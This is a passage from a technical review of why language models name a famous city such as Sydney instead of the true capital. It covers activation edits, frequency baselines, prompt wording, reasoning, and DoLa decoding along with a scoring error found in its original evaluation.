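The edit raises an answer's support by adding a multiple of the answer's own vector to h. If that vector points partly in the same direction as the rival's, the rival's score goes up as well. For each point that Canberra gains, Sydney gains

overlap = (w_Canberra · w_Sydney) ÷ (w_Canberra · w_Canberra).

Suppose Canberra starts at 12 and Sydney at 14, and the edit raises Canberra to 15. These are the results for two invented values of the overlap:

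| Overlap | Canberra after the edit | Sydney after the edit | Top city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 14 + 0.6 × 3 = 15.8 | Sydney |
| 0.2 | 15 | 14 + 0.2 × 3 = 14.6 | Canberra |

The two cities tie when the overlap is one third. In general, the rival stays ahead whenever

rival's old score + overlap × rise in the answer's score > answer's new score.

Ruscio and Thompson call the difference between the two sides the alternative's excess. The excess can be positive even when the overlap is small or zero. For example, if Sydney had started at 16 and Canberra had been at 15, Sydney would have won with no overlap.

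In the Qwen3 models, every failure with a positive excess stayed wrong after the edit, which follows arithmetically from the scores. Between 1 and 10 other failures per model also stayed wrong, presumably because a third token then had the highest score. The share of failures with a positive excess, where the original rival kept the edit from working, fell from 51% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, while the share that the edit could fix rose from 47% to 85%.

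Readable failures were harder to fix than unreadable ones with the same margin. In the Qwen3 models, the edit's success rate was 8 to 31 percentage points lower for readable failures, and a positive excess was roughly 1.2 to 2.5 times as common. Part of the reason is that the edit has a fixed target score, so it adds less to answers that start higher. With no overlap and a target of 15, a Canberra score of 10 gains 5 points and overtakes a Sydney score of 12. A Canberra score of 14 gains only 1 point and still trails a Sydney score of 16, though Canberra started 2 points behind in both cases. Consistent with this, readable answers started with more support and received smaller edits.

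That second case most resembles the Sydney error, since the right answer has strong support but the wrong one has even more. The headline figure of 83–92% may therefore be too high for errors like this. Among the failures that all three readers could read, the same edit worked 67–91% of the time.

### Do two cities in one country overlap?

The output vectors for Sydney and Canberra may have a large overlap because both are Australian cities. Several studies make this plausible, but none measures the output vectors of two cities in the same country.

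*Representational Capacity* (2026) compared token embeddings in several models and found that most pairs are nearly at right angles, which would give an overlap near zero. The more similar pairs tend to be related in spelling or meaning.

Theory suggests that words that appear in similar sentences, such as Sydney and Canberra, should have similar vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives such a result for models that learn to predict the next word. In experiments on parts of the Pile, *Probability Signature* (2025) found that tokens tend to have similar output vectors when the tokens just before them are similar. But words like "in" and "to" come before Toronto as often as before Sydney. This would make the vectors of cities somewhat similar in general, but no more similar for cities in the same country.

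Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words for closely related concepts appear together more often, and that the output vectors of Gemma 2B separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. If places work the same way, the vectors for cities in one country should be close together, but Nava and Wyart tested a general dictionary of concepts rather than a set of places. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use patterns of co-occurrence to explain why a simple linear probe can recover a city's latitude and longitude from a model's vectors.

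The closest test is an old one. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared the vectors of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

| Model | Cities in the same country | Cities in different countries |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.51 | 0.24 |
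| BERT, large version | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Cities in the same country had more similar vectors in every model, but the difference was tiny in GPT-2, the only one of these transformers that predicts the next word. Word2Vec has one fixed vector per word. For the other models, Liétard and colleagues took vectors from the last four layers as each model processed sentences such as "He lives in X". Vectors from those layers all tend to be similar, which may hide a real difference, and they are not the vectors used in the overlap formula.

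Cosine similarity alone doesn't determine the overlap, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors. With a similarity of 0.3, the overlap is 0.3 if the two vectors are equally long, but 0.6 if Sydney's is twice as long as Canberra's. If a tokenizer splits Canberra into "Can" and "berra", the relevant vector is the one for "Can", which has little to do with Australia. Anyone with an open model could measure the overlap directly for the fifty state capitals and their rivals.

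Even a large overlap between the Canberra and Sydney vectors would limit the edit more than the model. Ruscio and Thompson push h along Canberra's vector, but a model's layers can push it in any direction, including one that raises Canberra's score without changing Sydney's.

### The baseline and the frequency of words

A model could also prefer Sydney whatever the question, just because the name is common. Wang and Bagci's damaged models gave some reason to suspect this, and the baseline is a way to look for it in the final scores.

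In Ruscio and Thompson's eight models, the baseline favoured the chosen wrong token in 67–82% of failures, by 1.1 to 2.0 logits on average over all failures. When they took the average context from ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the test questions, the share was 64–75%. The baseline also correlates with word frequency, at 0.50 to 0.57. They estimated frequency from 8,000 lines of Wikipedia, each cut to 256 tokens. That sample has at most about 2 million tokens, so a small state capital might not appear in it.

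So far this supports the idea that common words have an unfair advantage, but part of the result comes from how the rival is chosen. The rival in each failure is the wrong token that won, and a winning token tends to have both parts of the margin in its favour. Kang and Choi's count of biased failures had much the same problem.

The result of the next test is harder to explain simply by frequency. Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with token frequency from the final vector. If common words were winning mainly because they are common, many right answers should then have come out ahead, but only 2–5% did. In the Qwen3 models it was about 1%, slightly fewer than when they removed a random direction. The edit did change which token came first, but usually to another wrong one.

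Three things could reconcile the two results. A correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 means that frequency accounts for only about 25–32% of the variation in the baseline, so removing it leaves most of the baseline in place. The question-specific part may also be negative, and then removing the whole baseline wouldn't be enough either. Finally, the removal changes every token's score, so if it takes 2 points from Sydney and 1 from Melbourne, Melbourne may become the top answer.

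Prominence may still matter. The baseline captures how strongly a model favours Sydney in any context, while the association between Sydney and Australia only affects the scores when the prompt mentions Australia. That association therefore belongs to the question-specific part, together with whatever information the model has about capitals. Removing the frequency direction tests whether Sydney wins because its name is common, but it barely tests the explanation based on co-occurrence counts.

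### Borrowing support from a prompt that works

Sometimes a model fails on one phrasing of a question and succeeds on another. Ruscio and Thompson collected 18 to 45 such pairs for each of the eight models and used them for activation patching. They ran the successful phrasing, copied some of its internal vectors at the last position into the run on the failing phrasing, and checked whether the right token now ranked first. As a control, they copied the corresponding vectors from a run in which the model correctly answered a question about a different fact.

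"Late" here means roughly the last quarter of the layers:

| Outputs copied | From the same fact | From a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| All late attention and MLP outputs | 65–100% | 0–7% |
| Late MLP outputs only | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Late attention outputs only | 24–64% | 0–36% |

The top row is not very surprising, because replacing everything the last layers add at the answer position nearly amounts to replacing the answer. The different-fact control is also easy to beat, because there is no reason to expect a run that is about to produce "Kyoto" to make "Canberra" more likely. A harder control would use a question with a different subject and the same relation.

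In the lower two rows, copying the late MLP outputs clearly beat the control in all eight models, but copying late attention did so in only two. The Qwen3 models, with 60 pairs each, showed the same pattern. Copying the MLP outputs clearly beat the control in all five, and copying attention did so in two.

This can be consistent with Geva and colleagues' account, in which attention extracts the answer. Attention may have extracted it before the last quarter of the network, and late MLPs may then have strengthened it. Copying an equally large band from the middle of the network also worked in 39–74% of cases, which fits that reading.

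But copying the same number of components scattered across all depths also worked in 43–80% of cases, and only one model did significantly better with the late ones. Ruscio and Thompson also copied the whole residual stream at the layer where the logit lens showed the answer most strongly. In most of the models, this worked far better than copying from a different fact. It worked no better, within the uncertainty, than copying at another nearby layer. So the right phrasing produces support for the answer that the wrong phrasing lacks, and this support can enter at many points in the model.

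Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether a readable answer affects the final scores. In 60 readable failures per model, they removed the direction that the lens uses to read the correct token. The correct token's final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction barely changed it. So the readable signal helps the right answer, but not enough for it to win. The drop isn't very surprising, because the removed direction is the correct token's output vector, slightly rescaled.

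### From the first token to the whole answer

All these successes concern the first token. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the answer's support at the first step and then let the models continue on their own, only 31–38% of the edited failures in the eight original models ended in a correct full answer. In the Qwen3 models it was 21–37%, still far better than the 1.5–5% they got there when they only ruled out words like "the".

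A first token such as "New" often fits several possible answers. This matters more for questions about people than for a name like Canberra, whose beginning few places share.

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found many errors of this sort in larger models. They added up the probability of every token that could begin the right answer under any of its accepted names, and looked for wrong answers where the total was at least 20%. In nine models further trained to follow instructions, these made up 16% of errors at the smallest sizes and 41–47% at 70 billion parameters or more. In about four-fifths of them, the model began correctly and then went wrong, for example by answering Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. In such a case, the probability of "Adam" may have been high because the model favored Adam Levine from the start.

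The remaining fifth are closer to the Sydney error. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the answer is Saint Petersburg and the model starts to write Moscow. One of the two ways this can happen is that the right answer's probability is split among several spellings, as it often is in smaller models and those without the further training. In one case the model gave "Saint" 24%, "St" 12% and "C" 13%. Together these make 49%, but each is below the 31% for "Mos", the start of Moscow. Canberra doesn't have several names like this, so splitting is unlikely to explain why it loses to Sydney.

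When large instruction-trained models fail, the right answer's probability is usually concentrated on one spelling, but a wrong token has a higher probability. The wrong token's average probability in these failures rose from 31% in the smallest Qwen model to 57% in the largest, and from 33% to 49% in the Llama models. In base models of similar sizes, it stayed at around 30%. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction training makes large models more decisive, including when they are wrong.

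This tempers the impression that wrong answers win mainly because right ones are weak. The two studies are compatible because Yeom and colleagues selected cases where the right answer had plenty of support, while Ruscio and Thompson averaged over all failures on a set of hard questions. Cases with a wrong first token and a well-supported right answer made up only 6% of all errors for Qwen2.5-72B and 10% for Llama-3.1-70B.

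Answers that name a better-known city could make up a larger share of the most capable models' errors about capitals, since those models seldom lack the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that they seldom lack it even when the required success rate is raised from 50% to 99%. But nobody has run these edits on questions chosen for their famous wrong cities, and an average over the strongest alternatives in PopQA doesn't show how much support Sydney has when it beats Canberra.

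## How the wording of the prompt and written reasoning change the answer

For their patching, Ruscio and Thompson used pairs of phrasings, only one of which worked. Anyone can change a prompt without access to the model's internals, but different changes do different things. "Australia's capital is" asks for the same fact in another form. "The capital of the country containing Toronto" puts the wrong city in the question. A multiple-choice question supplies the right answer along with wrong ones. A model that reasons in writing adds its own text, which may mention both cities, before it answers.

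### The form of the request

Jang and colleagues tested eight ways of asking for the capitals of their invented countries. Of their two copies of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, one had first read other capitals only as plain statements. The other had also read them as questions, dialogues, instructions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". Both then read the new facts about eleven times each, as statements scattered through Wikipedia text. The researchers tested 300 of the new facts and averaged the results over eight training runs:

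| Prompt | Trained earlier on statements only | Trained earlier on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

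The drop from 98.7% to 3.9% is striking because "X's capital is" is ordinary English and contains the word "capital". The last few words before the answer seem to matter most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only model from 0% to 94.8%, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the question made little difference.

Jang and colleagues don't report what the model outputs when it fails, which could be another invented capital or something that isn't a city at all. But they also ranked the 2,000 invented capitals against one another, and after the prompt "- Capital of X:" the statement-only model almost always put a wrong one first. So the problem isn't just that the model starts its answer with a word like "the".

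The model seems to have the fact but lack a general signal to produce the answer. When Jang and colleagues copied the vector at the last position of a successful prompt into the failing one at an early layer, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A vector from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did one from a question about currency (94.6%). In Ruscio and Thompson's transfers, vectors from a different fact hardly ever worked. The two results are compatible because Ruscio and Thompson copied outputs from late layers, which may already contain the answer, while Jang and colleagues copied a vector from before the model had retrieved it.

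The earlier training helped even when its entries paired each country with the wrong capital. A model that had first read such entries later got 68% of the new capitals right, averaged over the prompts "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:", compared with 1% for the statement-only model.

These failures are probably much rarer in ordinary models, which were trained on facts about real countries in many forms. The gap varies a lot even among small models. After statement-only training, Qwen2.5-1.5B named the correct capital 60.3% of the time when prompted with "- Capital of X:", presumably because it had already learned to answer such prompts in its original training.

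A weaker signal for the capital could still matter more for real countries, where a famous city may compete with it. In the invented sum based on Chughtai and colleagues' account, Canberra's margin over Sydney was 1.5k − 3, where k is how strongly the relation contributes. If the usual wording gives k = 3, Canberra leads by 1.5. If an unusual wording halves k, Sydney leads by 0.75. A model could then know the capital and name it when asked in the usual way, but say Sydney when the question is worded differently. Nobody seems to have measured this with real countries and their largest cities, though the experiment would be easy.

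### Mentioning a city raises its score

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a higher score to almost any word that appears in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. In one example, the prompt says that the capital of Canada is Ottawa and then asks what colour mangoes are on the inside. The earlier mention makes "Ottawa" a more likely answer, though usually still an unlikely one.

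Tests on GPT-2 XL and four Llama models placed a fact about something else, or a single random word, before each question. Words in this added text typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 without it, and mentioning them could make the model 10 to 100 times more likely to produce them. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, placing "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia".

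An effect of this size could easily change the answer when the two cities' logits are close. Suppose Canberra leads Sydney by 1.5 logits, which makes it about 4.5 times as likely. If mentioning Sydney multiplies its odds against Canberra by 10, Sydney's logit rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, relative to Canberra's. Sydney then leads by 0.8 logits and is about 2.2 times as likely. This example may overstate the effect, since the factors of 10 to 100 come from words that were very unlikely to begin with, and a city that is already a strong candidate may gain less.

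All 100 of Patel and colleagues' prompts have the form "The capital of the country containing Toronto is", and many name a famous city that isn't the capital, such as Los Angeles, Munich or Mumbai. If a model answers with the city in the prompt, either contextual entrainment or the city's fame could explain the answer, as in Arora and colleagues' questions.

Testing less famous cities would help separate the effect of a city's fame from the effect of mentioning it in the prompt. Patel and colleagues' list already includes Fort Smith, which is smaller than Little Rock, the capital of Arkansas. If models repeat Fort Smith as often as Los Angeles, fame has little effect. But Patel and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, so their results don't show how often models repeat either city.

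### Planting a wrong capital

A prompt can also state that the wrong city is the capital. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) introduced this test with 248 capitals and 62,992 prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated it on their 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. Their 47,299 prompts paired each country with the capitals of the others. The standard wording puts a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before a question in question-and-answer form.

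On average, the models gave the true capital only 30% of the time, although most of them had learned it. Larger models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between a model's size and how often it gave the true capital.

The result depends heavily on how the question is worded. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital in the question-and-answer form, but it did so 71% of the time when the prompt continued "The capital of Poland is" and 95% of the time when it continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-32B went from 2% in the question-and-answer form to 95% with the "Of course" wording, so both models evidently still stored the fact.

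One possible explanation is that a statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading comprehension exercise, where the right answer is whatever the passage says. The 2023 study similarly notes that the false statement makes it unclear whether the model should answer from its training or from the prompt. A model that answers London may therefore be following the prompt rather than being misled by a famous name.

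Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the one-line statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates on the false claim. The share of answers naming the planted entity rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. The median covers six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and books' authors, so it isn't specific to capitals. The rise ranged from 1 point in two GPT-2 models, which already gave the planted answer more than 90% of the time, to 57 points in Qwen3-Base-8B.

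A coherent story may sway a model more than a bare claim simply because the longer passage repeats the planted name. Repetition alone has a large effect. When the prompt just stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model preferred it in 85–97% of cases. A fairer test of coherence would compare the story with a list of bare statements that mentions the planted name equally often.

Adding text between the false statement and the question also changes the answer, but the direction varies by model. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells raised Pythia-2.8B's preference for the planted capital from 29% to 93%. In the 3-billion-parameter Ministral base model, the same text lowered that preference by 39 percentage points. Further training also had mixed effects. The instruction-tuned Ministral models gave the true capital 41 points more often than their base versions, while the further-trained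 Qwen3 models gave it 10 points less often than theirs.

We can't infer much about Sydney from these tests, because the planted city is always another country's capital. London is the right type of answer but has only a weak link to Poland. Sydney would start with a much higher score, so a false statement might need to add very little for the model to choose it. But the statement might also have less effect, because the training text may include many sentences explaining that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, while few people have needed to deny that London is the capital of Poland. No published test seems to plant a large city from the same country. Running one with the existing code would mostly require changing the list of planted cities.

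### Cues against the famous city

If mentioning Sydney helps it, warning a model about Sydney could backfire. The closest evidence comes from a version of the planted-capital test in which the prompt says that the capital of Poland is *not* London. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two cities and counted how often London came out ahead:

| Pythia model | Planted city preferred after "is London" | Planted city preferred after "is not London" |
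|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 96% | 97% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 68% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 9% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model treated the denial much like the claim. With no false statement in the prompt, it preferred the right capital to a random one at least half the time, so the denial seems to have pushed it towards the city that the prompt ruled out. The wording of the question also differed between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain the whole change. The larger models did respond to the word "not", but less reliably when it was further from the question. With 128 tokens about plant cells in between, the 12-billion-parameter model preferred the ruled-out city in 26% of cases.

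It might be safer to describe the capital without naming the better-known city, for instance by asking for the "seat of government" or adding that the capital is "not the largest city". In Jang and colleagues' tests, the statement-only model produced the invented capital 35.9% of the time after "The seat of government of X is" and 18.7% after "The main city of X is". Both prompts end in the same words as the training sentence, so the difference probably reflects the meaning of the phrases. But the model did far better with the word "capital", and the tests included no larger city as a rival answer.

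For real countries, the "main city" may well be different from the capital. Sydney is a reasonable answer for Australia. Yet *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) includes "The main city of" and "The chief city of" among its wordings of the capital question, alongside "The seat of government in". *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) uses "principal city of the government" in one wording and "metropolis" in another. An average over such wordings can't show whether mentioning government helps, and it may count some sensible answers as errors.

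These studies don't test adding "not the largest city" to the prompt. A test of that cue should include countries such as France, where it is false because the capital is also the largest city. If the cue changes the answer from Sydney to Canberra but also from Paris to Lyon, the model is just avoiding big cities.

### Choosing between given answers

A model can give one city a clearly higher probability than another and still answer with neither. Fouilhé and colleagues read the models' free answers and also compared the probabilities of the right answer and one wrong answer, without showing either in the prompt. Some small models never named the right author of a book in their free answers, but every model gave the right answer a higher probability than a random one at least half the time, for all six kinds of fact.

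The researchers take this as evidence that the models favour the correct answer even when they can't produce it. The 50% threshold is weak support, since random guessing would also reach it on average. The alternative answer was random, so even a high score would show only that a model can tell the right answer from an implausible one.

A multiple-choice test can detect the Sydney error only if Sydney is one of the options. In the invented sum, Sydney scored 6.5, Canberra 5 and Wellington 2. The model therefore answers Sydney to an open question, but picks Canberra when the only options are Canberra and Wellington, which hides the error. Oji and colleagues' models did worse with related wrong options than with random ones, so the choice of wrong options affects real models too.

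The prompt can also list the options. "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Canberra?" mentions both cities, so contextual entrainment should raise the probability of both, and if it helps them equally the margin stays the same. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" mentions only Sydney. Seeing both names helped people slightly in Hu and colleagues' study, but a model that already ranks Canberra a close second may gain nothing, because it has already retrieved the name. Tests should also vary the order of the options, because Gupta and colleagues saw a preference for option A in some middle layers.

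### Reasoning before the answer

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, use Canberra to explain why reasoning might help a model remember facts. A model could think through Australia's major cities, recall that some countries built a new city as their capital, and so arrive at Canberra. This is only an illustration, and their tests use general knowledge questions. They turned reasoning off by making the model leave its reasoning section empty:

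| Model | TriviaQA, reasoning off | TriviaQA, reasoning on | Natural Questions, reasoning off | Natural Questions, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 30.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% |

The two larger models gained a lot, while the small one gained almost nothing. Part of the gain may come from the models not being used to an empty reasoning section. Adding "think step-by-step" to the normal prompt helped by less than a point on average.

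Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B with a reward for correct answers, which raised its TriviaQA score from 60.1% to 70.0%. The written reasoning didn't become noticeably better. When the trained model was right and the original was wrong, the trained model had often just stated the answer earlier. So reasoning can improve recall without steps like those that lead from major cities to Canberra.

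#### Extra time and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tried to find out what in the reasoning helps. They used models that can answer with reasoning on or off, and two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Most of the detailed experiments used Gemini-2.5-Flash. In one, they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original:

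| Gemini-2.5-Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that recalls facts, all of them correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The meaningless text recovered most of the gain in ordinary accuracy. The last two rows come from a separate calculation, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from extra computation. Repeating "Let me think." many times helped more than including it once. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

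The content of the reasoning matters more when the model gets many attempts at each question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. The model was then more likely to answer correctly at least once than when it received filler of similar length. For example, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but the right one after reading a list of the earlier kings.

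Related facts could push a model toward either Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia. The history of Canberra would presumably make the right answer more likely. A list of Australia's largest cities would mention Sydney, and contextual entrainment could then make the model more likely to answer Sydney. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, the small DeepSeek model called Sydney the capital just after listing Melbourne and Brisbane.

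#### When the recalled facts are wrong

Gekhman and colleagues also checked the recalled facts with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning whose facts were all correct led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this gap may reflect how hard the questions are, because a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared sound and faulty reasoning on the same question. When they plotted the success rate with faulty reasoning against the rate with sound reasoning, the fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on one set of questions and 0.86 on the other. They read a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts still lower accuracy.

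I don't find the slope very convincing by itself. Some success rates come from as few as ten samples, and random error in the horizontal-axis values flattens a fitted line even if false facts don't lower the success rate. The average difference between the two rates on the same question would be easier to interpret.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers trained models on false capitals, such as Beijing for Spain, then asked them for the currency used in a country's capital. In all four cases that met the study's conditions, the model gave the country's true currency when it answered directly. When it had to name the capital first, it named the false one and then gave that city's currency. These cases show how a wrong city in the reasoning can carry over into a later answer, but four is a very small number, and a model can give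 Spain's currency without identifying its capital.

#### From Athens to Thessaloniki

A model can also recall the right capital and then switch to a wrong answer as it reasons. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that the first word of the reasoning strongly affects how some small DeepSeek models continue. Starting with "Okay" tends to produce long reasoning full of second thoughts, while "To" tends to produce a short, direct answer. The researchers tested this by forcing the reasoning to start with different words on arithmetic questions in unusual number bases and on CapitalQA, a set of simple questions about capitals.

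In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is asked for the capital of Greece. It answers Athens at once when its reasoning starts with "The", but Thessaloniki when it starts with "Okay". In the second case, the reasoning identifies Athens as the capital early on, then goes back and forth between the two cities and places Thessaloniki in both the north and the south of the country. By the time the model settles on Thessaloniki, Athens has appeared eight times in the reasoning and Thessaloniki eleven.

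This is weaker evidence than it seems that false claims lead to false answers, because the short response also contains false claims and still gets the answer right. It describes Athens as the capital of "the island of Greece". Repetition may have contributed to the switch, though one example can't show that.

If anything, the reasoning led away from the more prominent answer. Athens is both the capital and the largest city in Greece, and it is much larger than Thessaloniki, a fact included in the model's own reasoning. For Australia, the same kind of wavering could change the answer from Canberra to Sydney or the reverse.

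Across CapitalQA, the models did better with short, direct reasoning than with their usual longer reasoning. On the arithmetic questions, longer reasoning improved accuracy by up to 60%. These results probably differ from Gekhman and colleagues' because both the models and the questions were different. Their questions were hard enough that Gemini-2.5-Flash missed nearly half or most of them even with reasoning, which left a lot of room for improvement. A model that already gives the right capital immediately has little to gain from longer reasoning, and a small model may reach a wrong answer by reasoning longer.

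## Steering the model's internal state and changing how answers are decoded

A user can only change a model's input. Anyone who can run the model's code can also change its internal vectors partway through the computation, which researchers call steering, or change decoding, the rule that turns the final scores into words. Either method might correct the answer "Sydney" without retraining the model. Researchers can also use steering to test ideas about where an answer comes from.

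### Favouring the word that gained the most

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes the decoding rule. Chuang and colleagues illustrate it with a question about Washington State's capital. In their diagram, Seattle is a likely answer at every layer, while Olympia becomes likely only in the later layers. They suggest that Seattle is likely throughout because it fits the sentence, and that the later layers add factual knowledge. DoLa therefore favours the word whose probability has grown most since an earlier layer, even if another word is still more probable at the final layer.

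It gets the early probabilities from a logit lens and gives each word

score = log(final probability ÷ early probability).

Softmax turns these scores into new probabilities. Before that, DoLa drops every word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top word's. Here is the method with invented probabilities:

| City | Early layer | Final layer | Growth | Score | Probability under DoLa |
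|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | ×1 | 0 | 14% |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | ×6 | 1.79 | 86% |
| Tacoma | 0.001 | 0.02 | ×20 | dropped | 0% |

The cutoff here is 0.05. Without it Tacoma would win, because a tiny probability can easily grow twentyfold and still be tiny.

For any two cities that pass the cutoff, the score comes down to a difference between margins:

margin under DoLa = final margin − early margin.

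Olympia's margin over Seattle is log(0.05 ÷ 0.50) = −2.30 at the early layer and log(0.30 ÷ 0.50) = −0.51 at the final layer. DoLa subtracts the early margin from the final one, which gives +1.79. Olympia can therefore rank above Seattle under DoLa while still behind at the final layer, as long as it is less far behind than it was at the early layer.

The same rule can turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the cutoff removes only rivals with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability. Suppose Canberra's probability rises from 0.60 in the earlier layer to 0.70 in the final layer, while Sydney's rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Sydney passes the cutoff of 0.07, and its probability has grown fivefold while Canberra's has grown by only a sixth, so DoLa answers Sydney.

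In Hu and colleagues' curves for OLMo-2 13B, the bigger city led in the middle layers and the capital led at the end. DoLa would widen the capital's lead there, but the model was already right. DoLa can correct an error only when the bigger city leads at both of the layers it compares, and by less at the later one.

#### Which early layer?

Chuang and colleagues noticed that a language model's predictions stop changing at earlier layers for some words than for others. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year were still changing in the last few layers. Its predictions for words like "was", and for words copied from the question, had mostly stopped changing by the middle layers.

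For each word, DoLa picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It searches only the even-numbered layers in one block of the model, such as the upper half, and the researchers choose the block by trying each one on validation questions.

The ideal early layer would already rank Seattle highly but not yet reflect that Olympia is the capital. But the layer that differs most from the final one may differ only because the lens can't decode it, a problem Gupta and colleagues found in many early layers.

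### The original results

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models, mostly with TruthfulQA. One score in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form measures how often the model ranks the best answer above all the false ones, and another measures the share of probability that goes to true answers.

| Model | Best answer preferred, ordinary | With DoLa | Probability on true answers, ordinary | With DoLa |
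|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6% | 32.2% | 40.6% | 63.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3% | 28.9% | 43.3% | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8% | 31.1% | 46.9% | 64.6% |

The probability assigned to true answers rose by 13 to 23 points, but the three larger models hardly improved at picking the best answer.

DoLa also seemed to help when the models wrote their own answers. The share of answers that a judging model rated both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, partly because the models answered more often. LLaMA-33B declined to answer 38.1% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 8.2% with DoLa, while the share of its answers rated true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

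### A scoring error

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models and found a mistake in the original scoring.

Researchers normally score an answer of several tokens by adding up the tokens' log probabilities, which are never above zero, so a longer answer can't gain from its length. DoLa's raw scores need a softmax to convert them into log probabilities. The original evaluation skipped this step and added up the raw scores, which were positive in these tests, so every extra token raised an answer's total. With invented scores, a true answer of ten tokens at 1.0 each gets 10 and beats a false answer of six tokens at 1.5 each, which gets 9.

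On several TruthfulQA questions the right answer is also the longest, so this mistake made DoLa look better than it was. To see by how much, Da Silva and colleagues tried a version with no comparison of layers at all. They shifted a model's ordinary logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them. The table gives the share of the score that went to true answers:

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa, scored correctly | DoLa, original scoring | No DoLa, length bias added |
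|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 37.2% | 52.5% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 43.4% | 43.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 48.8% | 48.8% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6% | 39.5% | 61.2% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.6% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 68.0% |

In most of these models, the length bias alone does about as well as DoLa did under the original scoring. With correct scoring, LLaMA-7B and Pythia still gain a lot from DoLa, four others gain almost nothing, and Qwen2 72B gets much worse. The figures are also generous to DoLa, because Da Silva and colleagues searched over blocks of layers and cutoffs and reported the best setting they found.

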